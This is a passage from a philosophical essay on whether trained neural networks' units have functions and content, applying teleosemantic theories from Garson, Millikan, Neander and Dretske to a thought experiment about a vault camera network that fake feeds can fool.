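The result of Harding's test for misrepresentation depends on which task we use to score the network's output. Suppose that the feed is fake, the pedestal is empty and the unit fires. We correct the unit towards "no diamond" by setting c to 0. If the task is to predict the next frame, which still shows the fake diamond, the correction raises the loss from 0.01 bits to 6.6 bits, so by Harding's original test the unit had not misrepresented the diamond. If we score the same output as an answer to "Is the diamond there?", the correction lowers the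 loss from 6.6 bits to 0.01 bits, so the unit had misrepresented the diamond. Harding leaves the choice of task to the researcher, so to choose between these results we need a reason to say that one of the tasks is what the unit is for.

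## Whether training gives a network's parts functions

Biologists can say what a trait is for by identifying which of its effects explains why evolution kept it. That effect is the trait's selected-effect function. A heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and the sound did not.

The philosopher Justin Garson defends this account partly because it shows how an effect can seem to explain its own cause. For example, biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, so those zebras had more offspring than zebras without stripes, which is partly why zebras have stripes today.

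The account also supplies a standard of error, which covariation lacks. A heart's function depends on its history, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping and is failing at it. A state's correlations, by contrast, include its mistakes as well as its correct responses, so they can't distinguish the two. If a predator's state has the function of responding to bees, it is wrong when it responds to drone flies, even if the flies outnumber the bees. The camera unit could be wrong about fake feeds in the same way, but evolution never acted on it, so any function it has must come from somewhere else.

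### New functions within a lifetime

Brains raise the same difficulty. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, discusses a brain area that responds to words that follow the spelling rules of the reader's language. Neuroscientists say it has the function of recognising written words, although writing is too recent for evolution to have shaped the area for this.

One explanation is that learning is itself a form of selection. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One of its neurons fires at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers eating. Only red things bring a reward, so the brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the other. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving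 connection has acquired the function of causing the rat to eat, and that its activity represents something in the rat's new environment. (Whether it represents *edible* or *red* depends on whether we look at the mechanism that uses the state or the one that produces it.)

Many philosophers hold that only things that reproduce can have functions of this kind, and connections between neurons don't reproduce. Garson and Papineau see no good reason for the restriction. They think it is enough for one connection to outlast another because of what it does.

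Ruth Millikan, who did much to develop teleosemantics, instead derives the function of a new thing from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains this with Millikan's example of a chameleon. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. On a background that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism may produce a new pattern. Evolution never selected that pattern, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, because the mechanism hides the chameleon by producing patterns.

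The same holds for signals. A bee dances to show other bees where to find nectar, and the mechanism that produces the dance has the function of matching it to the nectar's location. A particular dance may then have the derived function of sending bees to the southeast, even if no bee has ever danced it before.

Garson and Papineau accept derived functions for some kinds of learning. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, neurons for the bell and for food become connected simply because they fire together. Nothing has selected the connection for its effects, but evolution gave the brain a mechanism for forming such connections.

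### One step of gradient descent

To find out which of these accounts fits a trained weight, we need to look at what training does to it. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that a unit with activation h feeds an output through a weight w, so that the output is wh. The training data contain a target t, the value that the output should have had. If we measure the error by its square,

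L = (t − wh)²,

then the slope of L with respect to w is −2(t − wh)h. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small step size η:

change in w = 2η(t − wh)h.

The weight therefore changes in proportion to the remaining error, t − wh, times the activation. Suppose w is 0.2, 2η is 0.1, and the camera unit fires (h = 1) in a scene whose target is 1. The output is 0.2, the remaining error is 0.8, and the weight rises by 0.08 to 0.28. If the target had been 0, the weight would have fallen by 0.02. If the unit is silent, h is 0 and the weight stays the same whatever the target is.

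Over many scenes, the weight w settles where the rises and falls cancel out. If activations and targets are always 0 or 1, this is where w equals the fraction of the unit's firings for which the target is 1. If the target is whether the next frame shows a diamond, the camera unit's weight settles at 1. If someone goes to the vault and records whether the diamond is there, the weight settles at 0.989. If the labeller trusts the screen instead of checking the vault, the weight settles at 1 again.

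So training keeps the weight because the unit's firing correlates with the recorded target, which is a label or a frame. The diamond appears nowhere in the formula, so if someone swapped it for a piece of glass and the activations and labels stayed the same, every update would too. Hearts were selected differently, because a heart that only looked as if it were pumping would not have kept an animal alive. The diamond does help explain the correlation when the labeller inspects the pedestal, since it affects both the firing and the label, but when the target is the next frame, the image is enough to explain it.

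The unit's own incoming weights change by a similar rule. If h = vx, where x is an earlier activation and v the weight on it, then

change in v = 2η(t − wh)wx.

Because of the extra factor w, training adjusts what a unit responds to only as far as later layers use the unit. The idle unit in the earlier example of an interpretability illusion had an outgoing weight of 0. As long as that weight stays at 0, this error doesn't change the unit's incoming weights, so training isn't preserving the unit's responses for any effect on the output.

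### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Coelho Mollo and Millière write that language models "undergo selection pressures" in training. The obvious objection is that gradient descent has no population to select from. Evolution works on many varied organisms, some of which die without offspring. Ordinary training adjusts a single network in which each weight has one value at a time, so there are no competing variants to eliminate. Marstaller and colleagues did use selection among variants, but most developers don't train networks that way.

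Selected-effect theorists can't simply drop the requirement, since many things persist because of their effects without having functions. In an old counterexample that Garson retells, a hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas. The leak persists because the gas knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it, but knocking out scientists isn't the leak's function. Similarly, hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting erosion isn't the function of their hardness.

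Garson first replied that the rocks aren't a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then gave the example of rocks in a tumbler, which grind each other down. In response, Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this requirement because none of them uses anything that another needs.

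In the brain, competition of this kind can be hard to distinguish from simple growth and decay. Kittens that spend their first months with one eye closed lose most of the connections from that eye to the visual cortex. Kittens raised in darkness keep normal connections from both eyes, so disuse can't be the whole explanation. The active eye's connections seem to displace the others, perhaps by taking up a growth factor that all of them need. Garson contrasts such cases with connections that strengthen just because they are often active. He denies that this creates new functions, since otherwise an epileptic seizure could become a function of the neurons that produce it.

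Weights that feed the same output do affect one another. Suppose the camera unit and the diamond unit both feed an output for "diamond present", with weights that start at 0. Without fake feeds, the units always fire together and their weights receive the same updates, so each weight ends at 0.5. The network then sees one fake feed, which activates only the camera unit, followed by another real diamond. The table shows both weights, first with a labeller who checks the vault and then with one who trusts the screen. The last row assumes that fake feeds keep appearing and that each labeller keeps labelling the same way.

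| Weights (camera unit / diamond unit) | Labeller goes to the vault | Labeller trusts the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any fake feed | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| After one fake feed | 0.450 / 0.500 | 0.550 / 0.500 |
| After the next genuine diamond | 0.455 / 0.505 | 0.545 / 0.495 |
| In the long run | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The diamond unit is inactive during the fake feed, so its weight doesn't change. It changes at the next real diamond, because the change in the camera unit's weight has left an error to correct. How each weight changes therefore depends on how much of the target the other already accounts for. The remaining error works somewhat like the growth factor in the kittens' brains, since error that one weight removes can no longer strengthen another.

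The comparison is imperfect because both weights respond to the whole error within a single step, so their competition appears only over several steps. A weight that has fallen to 0 can also grow back, unlike a dead neuron. But many training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each step. If they shrink it by 1%, a weight that updates from the error don't restore loses half its size in 69 steps, so a large weight lasts only because it keeps reducing the error. This is close to Garson and Papineau's idea that one connection outlasts another because of what it does.

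A defender of gradient descent as selection also has to explain where the variants are. They could be all the possible small changes to the weights, with each step picking the best, but the rejected changes are never tried. Gradient descent calculates from the slope which change would help, whereas the rat actually ate the blue things and got nothing. This difference matters less once a weight has settled, because its effects then keep the error low, and any drift from its value produces an error that pushes it back. Selected-effect theorists usually care more about why a trait has lasted recently than about how it first arose, so this may be all they need.

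Training is also cumulative, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Garson and Papineau cite this as another difference between natural selection and the sorting of rocks on a beach. Describing gradient descent as differential retention seems defensible, but it relies on a loose reading of "resource". Garson's 2012 definition also required a *biological* population, though his later version drops the word. He counts artifacts as an exception to the rule that biologists don't give inanimate things functions.

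### Functions derived from the training procedure

The argument about populations doesn't apply to derived functions. As Roloff stresses, a product needs no selection history of its own if the mechanism that made it has one. Programmers copy the code for gradient descent from project to project because networks trained with it perform well, so the code has a history of reproduction and selection. The code's function is like that of the chameleon's skin, since it has to produce weights that suit whatever data the developers supply. The trained weights derive their functions from the code, even if no one has trained a network on diamonds before.

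The weights' function depends on how we describe the training procedure. The code alone has the function of reducing the error on any targets it is given, which would give the camera unit the derived function of helping to match the labels. If the procedure includes the labellers and their instructions to look for diamonds, the unit may have the function of helping to detect diamonds. Garson raised a similar worry about the brain area for reading, which might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations. It isn't clear how to decide among these.

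Garson and Papineau argue that learning can create functions by itself, and they cite a disputed case involving drugs as evidence. An unexpected reward such as food normally releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind the successful behaviour. Some drugs release dopamine directly. Garson and Papineau say the drug user's behaviour acquires the function of obtaining the drug as a result, although the mechanism evolved for pursuing real rewards.

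Roloff replies that the strengthened connections still have functions derived from the normal learning mechanism. Millikan requires only that a product come about in roughly the way that explains the mechanism's past successes. If the match had to be exact, a belief that came about in an unusual way wouldn't count as a belief, and there could be no false beliefs.

In the vault example, the label corresponds to dopamine and the diamond to food. If a labeller mistakes a fake feed for a real diamond, the camera unit's weight increases as much as it would for a real one. If the unit's function comes from the updates alone, its function is to match labels, and the labeller's mistake helped give it that function. If the function derives from a procedure for detecting diamonds, the mistake is an unfavourable condition under which that procedure went slightly wrong. The unit's function is then still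 to detect diamonds, and its response to the fake feed is an error.

### What makes a network a stop-sign detector?

Developers' intentions may also give a network functions directly, just as a hammer is for driving nails because people made it for that. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what makes a network a stop-sign detector. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. The bank says the score represents her creditworthiness, and Lucie wants to know what makes it represent that.

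The network's structure can't determine what SmartCredit's score of 550 for Lucie means, since the same program could have learned to assess political affiliation or guess people's favourite films from a different training set. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. Under the update rule, training kept its weights because they helped to match these scores. So 550 might mean that a human assessor would have given Lucie that score. But the bank built the network to measure creditworthiness, so 550 might instead describe how creditworthy she is.

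Suppose the assessors had unfairly marked down everyone from one part of the city. A network that copied this unfairness would do what training selected it to do, but not what the bank built it to do. Intuitively, the bank's purpose is the standard that matters to Lucie.

Designers don't have intentions for most of a network's internal parts, though. Lucie also points to a number in the middle of the calculation, 13,483, and asks what it means about her. The bank answers that it doesn't mean anything by itself. No designer had a purpose in mind for that number, so if functions came only from designers' intentions, the bank would be right. The same is true of the vault's camera unit and diamond unit, which no designer gave a purpose. The owner can decide what the reporter's answers are supposed to mean, but not what the predictor's internal states mean.

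Intentions would also make the account circular, as they did when we used them to rescue Dretske's learning period. This matters less to someone who wants to explain only the content of networks and can take human thoughts for granted. But if we translated the camera unit using the developers' intentions, the owner would learn only what the developers hoped the unit would detect, and the owner wants to know whether it does detect that.

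### Networks without the right history

If functions come from history, two physically identical things can differ in content. The best-known illustration is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of a living person that forms in a swamp by chance. He would walk and talk as the original did, but no selection or learning shaped his brain, so on historical theories his thoughts are at first about nothing. A Swamp LLM would be a language model whose weights formed by chance but match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers but wouldn't meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement of a history of selection or learning.

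Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* starts from the idea that a thing means what some process has optimised it to reflect. Demski distinguishes historical optimisation, where such a process really occurred, from structural optimisation, where we can predict many of a thing's features by assuming it serves a purpose well. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. If that is enough for meaning, gas atoms that briefly happen to spell "1+1=2" also mean something. Demski treats this as a choice between two reasonable notions and doesn't claim to have settled it.

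Demski also reports Papineau's reply that teleosemantics is like the claim that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid with all of water's visible properties doesn't refute that claim. On this view, teleosemantics only has to fit the actual world, where Swampman doesn't exist. Demski also suggests a different reply, that Swampman's brain begins to adjust his thoughts to his surroundings as soon as he looks around, so they gradually acquire meaning. A network with frozen weights can't do this by further training.

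For networks, the same problem can arise through ordinary training. The two labellers from the table, one who goes to the vault and one who trusts the screen, could each train a network without fake feeds, so that their labels agree in every case. If the networks also start with the same weights and see the same scenes in the same order, they end up with identical weights. On a historical theory that takes into account how the labels were produced, the first network's output could be about the diamond and the second's about the image. When a fake feed arrives, both networks give the same output, but it might be an error in only one of them. A researcher who had the weights but no record of the training couldn't determine by any test whether a network's output was an error.

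Some people will take this as a reason to prefer the structural notion, on which the two networks must have the same content. But that notion doesn't determine what the content is. If we leave out fake feeds, the content could equally be the diamond or the image, as it could under covariation, and if we include them, we again have to decide which unusual conditions count.

Historical theories of function can handle copied weights more easily than Swampman, who forms by chance, because a copy of a trained network comes from the original by a reliable process. Even theorists who insist on reproduction can therefore let the copy inherit the original's functions. Developers also often train several versions of a network, copy the one with the best test results and discard the rest. This is selection among real variants, and it could give a unit a function if having that unit explains why its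 network did best.

Developers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Merging the networks from the last row of the table, with weights of 0 / 1 and 1 / 0, gives 0.5 / 0.5. Training without fake feeds produced the same weights, but here no training step kept either weight at 0.5. By the standard of differential retention, the merged weights therefore have no function of their own yet, though they might gain one if the developers tested the merged network and kept it for its performance. A derived function is easier to defend, because people merge networks to get one that can do what both parents did. But these parents handle fake feeds differently, so it's unclear which of them the merged network should match. Under the structural notion, content doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so the merged network has whatever content the network trained without fakes has.

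Fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data, can change a weight's function without changing the weight much. Suppose a network first learned to predict frames and is then trained on labels from someone who visits the vault. If a weight stays the same because any change would now make the network match the labels less well, it persists for a new reason, and on a theory that bases functions on recent selection, it has a new function. A weight whose unit is silent throughout the new training also stays the same, but only because its updates are all zero, so any function it has must come from the earlier training. Garson accepts that a single trait can have conflicting functions from different selection processes, so a partly retrained network might contain units that are correct by one standard and wrong by the other.

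## Functions of the producer, and the step from image to object

Suppose training does give functions to the weights leading to a unit. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that such functions determine content: a state is about C if the mechanism that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to C. Here, "in response to" means that C causes the mechanism to produce the state. If natural selection favoured a visual system partly because red things put it into a certain state, that state has the content *red is present*. In a network, the producer of a unit's activation is everything between the input and the unit.

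### Worms and worm-shaped images

Neander's main example is the T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain. They fire when something small and elongated moves along its long axis, as a worm does, and their firing usually makes the toad attack. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes the circuit, which looks a lot like a small artificial network. Retinal cells feed two intermediate groups, one that excites the T5(2) cells and one that inhibits them. The balance between the two determines which shapes make the T5(2) cells fire, much as positive and negative weights determine which inputs activate a unit.

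Neander thinks the firing represents this shape and movement, rather than a worm or a meal. Balthazar sets out Neander's test in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. Something causes an effect because it is D, rather than because it is Q, if D without Q would have produced the effect but Q without D would not. A piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement makes the cells fire, and food without that shape and movement does not. The cells can still misrepresent, for example when an experimenter makes them fire with an electrode.

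The producer's function settles which property the state is about, but not which link in the causal chain it is about. The toad responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on its retina. Neander accepts that if selection favours doing one thing by doing another, it favours both. The producer therefore has both functions, and the theory implies that the state represents both the worm and the retinal pattern.

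The same test gives the wrong result when we apply it to the links in the causal chain. It selects the image rather than the diamond, because the camera unit fires in response to a fake feed but not to a diamond behind a capped lens. Neander could answer that the test compares two properties of one cause, whereas the diamond and the image are separate causes, but then she needs another way to choose between them.

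### Means and ends

Her solution adds a condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state whose producer has both functions is about the distal item if selection favoured responding to the proximal item as a means of responding to the distal one, and not the reverse. Responding to retinal patterns helped toads because it was a way of responding to worms, so the toad's state is about worms.

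For the camera unit, the result depends on how the labels were made. If someone visited the vault to record the labels, responding to the image reduced the error because diamonds usually produce such images, so the unit responded to diamonds by responding to the image. If the labeller only watched the screen, training required only that the unit respond to the image, and the condition gives no reason to include the diamond in what the unit represents.

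Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes Neander's asymmetry as one of information, in which the retinal image carries information about the worm but not vice versa. On Dretske's 1981 definition, a signal carries information only about what it makes certain. This would reverse the asymmetry in the vault, because the diamond makes the image certain but the image does not make the diamond certain. Neander avoids this by defining information causally, so that an effect carries information about its cause whatever the probabilities.

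Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that the problem of distal content remains even for Neander's theory. In his example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads have evolved to catch only the red ones because they need potassium. The toads responded to potassium by responding to redness, so on Neander's theory their state should mean *potassium-rich snack*. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent surface properties, not hidden ones. Garson concludes that she must either change her solution to the distal content problem or accept hidden contents.

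The vault's owner would welcome content that concerns hidden properties, such as being a diamond. Suppose the labellers had tested the hardness of every stone. The unit would then have responded to shape and sparkle as a means of responding to diamonds, so it would be wrong about a glass copy. If its content were limited to surface properties, it would be right about the copy, but that would not help an owner who wants to know whether the stone is real.

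### More than one route to the same state

Dretske's 1986 solution starts from a simpler organism. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down along the Earth's magnetic field, towards mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up into water where the oxygen kills them. This looks like an error if the state of their internal magnets is about oxygen, but not if it is about the local magnetic field. Dretske concedes that an organism with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". The same applies to a network that gets all its input from one camera.

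He then supposes that an object F produces two different stimuli, S1 and S2, perhaps a sight and a sound, and that either is enough to produce the state R. R isn't about either stimulus, because the other produces it just as well, whereas F is common to both routes.

Adding a second sensor to a network doesn't automatically create a second route of this kind. The diamond unit needs both the image and a clean log, so together they work like a single proximal condition. For a different possibility, suppose the owner adds a scale under the pedestal and a laser that scans the stone, and a thief can fake only the camera feed.

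| What makes the unit fire | Lens capped, diamond there | Fake feed, diamond gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in the image (camera unit) | silent | fires |
| Diamond in the image and a clean log (diamond unit) | silent | silent |
| Diamond in the image or the right weight on the scale | fires | fires |
| Any two of camera, scale and laser | fires | silent |

The unit in the third row has two routes in Dretske's sense, so it has a better claim to be about the diamond than the diamond unit does. But it's a worse burglar alarm, because a fake image is enough to make it fire. On Dretske's account, it represents the diamond and misrepresents whenever the feed is fake. A theory of content can therefore imply that a unit is about the diamond without giving the owner any reason to trust it. The unit in the last row is better in both respects, since no single instrument is involved in all its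 firings and a thief would have to fake two instruments to fool it.

### New signs and frozen weights

Even when a system can detect an object by several routes, its internal state could still have an either-or content. R could mean *S1 or S2 is present*, and the last unit could mean *at least two instruments report a diamond*. Dretske's answer depends on learning. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can also learn to recognise their smell. The list of stimuli that produce its snake state can keep growing while the snake stays the same, so no fixed list of stimuli gives the state's content over the animal's life.

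At any moment, though, the list is finite. Dretske therefore spoke as if R also had a second content that changes over time, which Garson considers a mistake. Garson argues that content has to match function, and that the mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever signs learning adds. No mechanism found throughout the species has the function of producing R in response to one particular list.

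Slater (1990) argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's account fails to allow for misrepresentation, even with its learning requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requirement seems to rule out animals' innate perceptual states. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988.

A network in training can learn a new sign only if it still makes errors that the sign would help correct. Suppose the owner adds the scale after the network has learned to match every label from the camera alone. No error remains to change the weights, so the network doesn't start using the scale, however well its readings correlate with the diamond. To make the network learn this sign, the developers would need scenes in which the camera fails, such as ones with a capped lens.

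Once the developers freeze the weights, the network can't learn new signs. If distal content requires a present ability to learn them, a unit could lose its distal content at that point, even though its behaviour stays the same. Likewise, a person who lost the ability to learn new signs of snakes would stop thinking about snakes, which is hard to believe. Garson's version seems better here, because a function that comes from history can survive freezing. But it leaves open the earlier question of whether the training procedure's function concerns diamonds or only labels.

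Language models complicate this because they can learn new signs from a prompt while their weights are frozen. If the prompt explains that a blue lamp means the diamond is in place, a model can then use the lamp as a sign. But the explanation is part of the input, so if input length is limited, the complete inputs that activate a given state still form a fixed, finite list, as they do for a frozen image classifier.

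### The same state in changing light

Schulte looks for the needed variety within a single sense. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same while the sensory input varies widely. For example, an object 1 cm tall can produce the same state in a toad whether its image on the retina is 2° or 32° high. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. No single type of retinal pattern normally causes the state, so the object is the only cause present in every normal case.

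Schulte adds two conditions. The first, naturalness, requires the content to be the least disjunctive of the normal causes, which excludes a long list of retinal patterns. The second, immediacy, makes the nearest cause the content if several are equally natural, so the toads in the potassium example represent a red speck rather than a potassium-rich snack.

Garson makes three criticisms of this account:

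- Constancy mechanisms are only one way of mapping many inputs to one state, and Schulte gives no reason to exclude the others, such as a state that both sight and sound can produce.
- The naturalness condition is ad hoc, while Dretske's solution only points out that some creatures can learn new signs.
- Immediacy doesn't help with distality, because redness and potassium are properties of the same insect.

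Garson anticipates the reply that Schulte only wanted to explain perception, but he counts a more general theory as a better one. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) responds that the criticisms fail and that Garson's Dretskean alternative has two problems, one empirical and one about changing response functions. An empirical problem could arise if some perceptual systems cannot learn new signs at all. A problem about response functions could arise if learning gives mechanisms new functions, as Garson believes, because each new sign could then change what the producer is supposed to respond to. Its function at any given time might then be to respond to a finite list of signs after all.

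Adams and Maher argue in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that constancy mechanisms don't differ enough from mere sensory responses to make a state representational.

A network that recognises diamonds in any light and from any angle has something like a constancy mechanism. But Balthazar points out that Schulte's argument requires the mechanism to have dealt with varied inputs during the history that gave it its function. If a species had always lived in the same light, each object would have come with the same pattern of light, and the pattern would be as good a candidate as the object for what the mechanism represents. Suppose the vault's network trained only on noon footage from one fixed camera, and its unit happens to work at dusk too. The ability to work at dusk played no part in why training kept the unit's weights, so it can't help give the unit distal content.

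Developers often vary their training data by cropping, rotating or brightening the photographs. The network then has to produce the same answer for very different pixels. But the edited versions all come from one stored photograph, so the editing alone gives no reason to think the unit represents the stone rather than the photograph. Footage of one stone at different hours and from several cameras would give a better reason, because the stone is the nearest source those images share.

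### A ratio that stays constant

Even when the lighting varies, a proximal property, one of the light reaching the eye, may remain a candidate for what a visual state represents. Balthazar describes two adjacent surfaces, a white one that reflects all the light and a grey one that reflects half. Under a light of intensity 6, the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the grey one. If the light drops to 3, it receives 3 and 1.5, but the light from the white surface is still twice as bright as the light from the grey one. A simple visual system could achieve constancy by treating the brightest region as white and judging the others relative to it.

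In this system, the state for white always occurs together with a property of the incoming light, that of being the brightest. If a light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and one of 9 falls on the grey surface, the eye receives 3 from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey, and the system identifies the grey surface as white. The light has this property both in this error, where the white surface isn't the cause, and in every successful case. The property therefore meets Schulte's standard for a normal cause as well as whiteness does.

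The same thing happens in a network that divides each pixel by the brightest pixel in the image. The two surfaces get the values 1 and 0.5 under both even lights, and 0.67 and 1 under the uneven light. Dividing by a common value is a standard way to make a network less sensitive to lighting. The result is a simple property of the input rather than an endless list of pixel patterns.

Schulte could reply that whiteness is more natural than a relation between two brightness values. Balthazar answers that colour depends on relations too, because an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant higher one. One could instead describe the surface by the share of light it reflects, but very different physical mechanisms can produce the same share, so that property may be disjunctive.

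This objection works better for colours than for diamonds. Diamonds have a common crystal structure, while their images share no obvious simple property. But if this is why the unit represents the diamond, naturalness explains the content and constancy adds little. Favouring natural kinds also makes it hard for any unit to represent an image, which was already a problem for Rupert's theory.

### Caused by the diamond, or varying with it

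For a state to represent C, Neander requires its producer to have the function of responding causally to C. Collier argues that the state only needs the function of covarying with C, whether or not C causes it. A worm's being food doesn't make the toad's cells fire, but the firing covaries with the presence of prey, and that covariation helped toads survive. On Collier's theory, the firing therefore represents both a worm-like shape and prey.

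Neander sees such double contents as a defect, but Collier thinks the two contents explain different things. The shape content explains how the toad's visual system works, including why the toad attacks a distasteful red earthworm. The prey content explains why attacking is appropriate. Ganson raises another difficulty for the causal requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We judge distance partly from visual cues that are statistically related to distance but not caused by it.

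The vault's log is a cue of this kind. Suppose a unit reads only the log and fires as long as no alarm has sounded. The absence of burglars explains both the silence and the diamond's continued presence, but the diamond doesn't cause the silence. On the causal version, this unit can't represent the diamond. On Collier's version it can, provided training kept it because its firing covaried with the diamond's presence. On the causal version, a unit in a predictor also can't represent the next frame, because a future frame can't cause a present activation. Neander limits her theory to perceptual states, so she could leave such units to another theory.

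Collier's version creates a problem for the owner, because the camera unit could have the function of covarying with the image as well as with the diamond. Being worm-shaped and being prey are properties of one object, so a toad's state can represent one correctly and the other incorrectly without much confusion. But if the camera unit has both contents when the feed is fake, it represents the image correctly and the diamond incorrectly, and an owner who reads it still doesn't know which answer to act on.

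### Photographs, drawings and words

Some networks have units that respond to the same subject in very different inputs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. One of its units responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and images of the word "spider". These inputs share no single visual pattern, so they seem to be several routes to one internal state.

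Later work found similar states in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic reported that a direction in one model's activations responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had found the direction using text alone. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing between prompt and answer used the same internal features in all three languages, while other features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language.

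These results count against the most proximal contents. A state that works the same way in three languages isn't about a particular string of letters, and CLIP's unit isn't about a particular arrangement of colours. But the unit's inputs, such as a drawing of Spider-Man or the word "spider", can appear without any spider nearby. These inputs share a subject, so the evidence supports a content like *spider* better than *there is a spider here*.

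This difference can matter a great deal. When Goh and colleagues attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A unit in the vault's network that responded to diamonds in photographs, drawings and words might also fire if a thief took the stone and left a card reading "diamond". Its firing would correctly indicate that the scene has something to do with diamonds, but the owner needs a state that changes when the diamond is gone.

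## Functions of the consumer

Neander looks for a state's content among the conditions that produce the state, which always include the camera image. Ruth Millikan looks instead at what happens afterwards. When something small and dark moves past a frog, its visual system (the producer) goes into a certain state, and its motor system (the consumer) responds by shooting out the tongue. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state is about something in front of it and not about its retina, because this response has fed frogs by catching flies, never by catching patterns of light on the retina.

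### What the frog needs

The producer and the consumer each have a selected-effect function, which for the frog's motor system is catching food. Millikan calls an explanation of how the consumer performed its function in the past a Normal explanation. She defined this in 1984 as "a preponderant explanation for those historical cases where a proper function was performed". The capital N distinguishes it from what is statistically normal, since most of a frog's strikes might miss.

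A complete Normal explanation of the consumer's success includes every relevant condition, even that gravity stayed constant. The least detailed one, as Artiga explains in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, includes only the conditions that mattered most. The state's content is the condition this explanation must include.

Both the fly and the retinal pattern helped the frog eat, since without the pattern the tongue wouldn't have moved. To separate their roles, Artiga holds fixed the internal state that triggers the tongue and asks what else success requires. If a projector put the right pattern on the retina with no fly present, the frog would catch nothing. If an electrode triggered the state while a fly happened to be within reach, the frog would eat, whatever was on its retina. Given the state, success therefore depends on the fly and not on the pattern.

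Papineau puts this in a general form. If a state R makes the consumer behave in way B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. One of his examples is the vervet monkey, which looks up when it hears a particular alarm call. Looking up helps if there is an eagle, so the call is about eagles, even if passing clouds and airplanes cause most of the calls. Monkeys can tolerate many false alarms because looking up takes little effort and missing an eagle can be fatal. A state's content therefore doesn't depend on how often the state is wrong.

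A false state can also lead to success by luck. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It gets water, but its belief about the stream is still false.

Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) applies the theory to Dretske's magnetic bacteria. The bacteria need water with little oxygen, so the state of their magnets represents where such water is, and misrepresents this when a bar magnet leads them elsewhere. If Millikan is right, a system with only one way of detecting something can still misrepresent it, which Dretske had doubted. A network with a single camera could then represent the diamond, if some consumer in the network needed the diamond to be there.

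### States that describe and direct

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if it is a shopping list and in the list if it is an inventory. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls states like the shopping list directive, because their function is to guide the consumer to bring something about. The content of a descriptive state, which is like the inventory, is a condition that must hold if the consumer is to succeed in the way it was designed to. For example, a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help keep them dry as intended only if there is one.

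Some states both describe how things are and direct what to do. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu states, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, for example, it calls its chicks. The call has the directive content *come here and eat* and the descriptive content *there is food here now*. Millikan argues that such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal with only separate descriptions and directives would have to combine them by inference before it could act, whereas the call brings the chicks to the food without that step.

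The camera unit looks like a state of this kind. Its weight to the output is fixed, so its firing always raises the forecast of a diamond, with no separate goal in between. We could therefore translate it as a description of the scene, an instruction to forecast a diamond, or both. An owner given only the description might not realise how closely the unit is tied to the forecast.

Ward (2026) would probably deny that the camera unit is directive, because it always pushes the same output in the same direction. On this account, a directive representation helps explain how a system achieves an outcome under varying conditions, and it must be separable from any particular behaviour. A planner's goal state might qualify if it led the planner to lock a door on one occasion and call the guards on another.

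### Fly, food or small dark thing

Holding the state fixed excludes the retinal pattern, but it doesn't determine which property of the fly the frog represents. The frog benefited because the fly was nutritious, small enough to swallow and not poisonous. Millikan's theory is usually taken to favour *frog food*, since that is what a frog's stomach needs. Other theorists prefer *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*.

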